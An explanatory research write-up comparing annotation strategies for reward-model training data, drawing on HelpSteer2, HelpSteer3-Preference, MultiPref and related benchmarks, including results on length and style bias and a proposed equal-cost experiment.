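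For HelpSteer2, three people rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, and two more did so if the first three disagreed widely on helpfulness. The vendor's staff then reviewed every rating at least twice. The team kept three ratings per response and dropped about half of all ratings, which implies that it collected roughly 12 for each finished pair of responses, not counting the reviews. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.465 in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after clearer instructions, reviews and the removal of unreliable raters, and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering.

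Researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model as a reward model on several datasets. It scored 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with Open Assistant, 73.9% with HH-RLHF and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had only one rater per response. HelpSteer2 had more raters and at least two reviews of every rating, as well as different prompts, better responses and stricter filtering. The gap between the two HelpSteer scores therefore doesn't show whether redundant labels or review helped.

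HelpSteer3-Preference comes closer to a test of expertise because Wang and colleagues trained reward models on its subsets separately, starting each from the same language model. They evaluated the reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test whether a model can distinguish correct responses from flawed ones.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
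| General subset | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics subset, raters with a relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code subset, raters with software engineering experience | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual subset, fluent speakers | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All subsets | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The reward model trained on the science specialists' labels was about as good as the one trained on the general raters' labels, with about a quarter as many pairs. Each specialist label may have been more useful, or a few thousand pairs may be enough for these benchmarks. Shen and colleagues found that adding pairs often did not improve results on RewardBench, and that choosing a dataset suited to the task mattered more. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, where expertise should help most, the model trained on the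 science subset scored 63.0% and the one trained on the general subset scored 63.6%.

The code subset did worst on JudgeBench's coding questions, at 54.8%, compared with 59.5% for the general subset. Wang and colleagues think this is because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark counts only correctness. If so, the engineers followed their instructions, and the low score reflects the difference in standards.

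Several votes, filtering and specialists also did not prevent a bias toward longer responses. The model trained on the general, science and code subsets chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual subset, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The multilingual subset had raters managed by another vendor and prompts from another source, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

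The more length-sensitive reward model nevertheless produced the better language model according to AI judges. On the Arena Hard benchmark, training with this reward model raised the score from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Style may explain part of the advantage. In *From Lists to Emojis*, GPT-4 chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time when nothing else differed.

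Buying more pairs doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model. Adding multilingual pairs made HelpSteer3-Preference's English model worse, although raters had labeled those pairs as carefully as the English ones.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained reward models on redundant labels and on expert-reviewed labels at equal cost. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) has a similar design, but it covers language tasks other than reward modeling and does not include experts. It fixes the budget at 12,000 labels and compares 12,000 items with one label each against 4,000 items with a majority vote of three.

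A team could run much of the missing experiment with MultiPref, which has two crowdworker labels and two expert labels for each pair. If an expert label costs as much as four crowdworker labels, a budget for 8,000 crowdworker labels could buy one on each of 8,000 pairs, two on each of 4,000 pairs, or one expert label on each of 2,000 pairs. Training the same reward model on each version several times, with different random samples, would show whether the differences are larger than chance. About 26% of the labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank*, so the effective samples would be smaller.

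The dataset cannot be used to test a vote of three ordinary raters, or review by someone who sees the first label. Testing against the experts' labels would also favor the reward model trained on them, while testing against the crowdworkers' labels would favor the other two. A fairer test would use pairs with checkable answers for questions of fact, and the preferences of a separate group of users for questions of taste.
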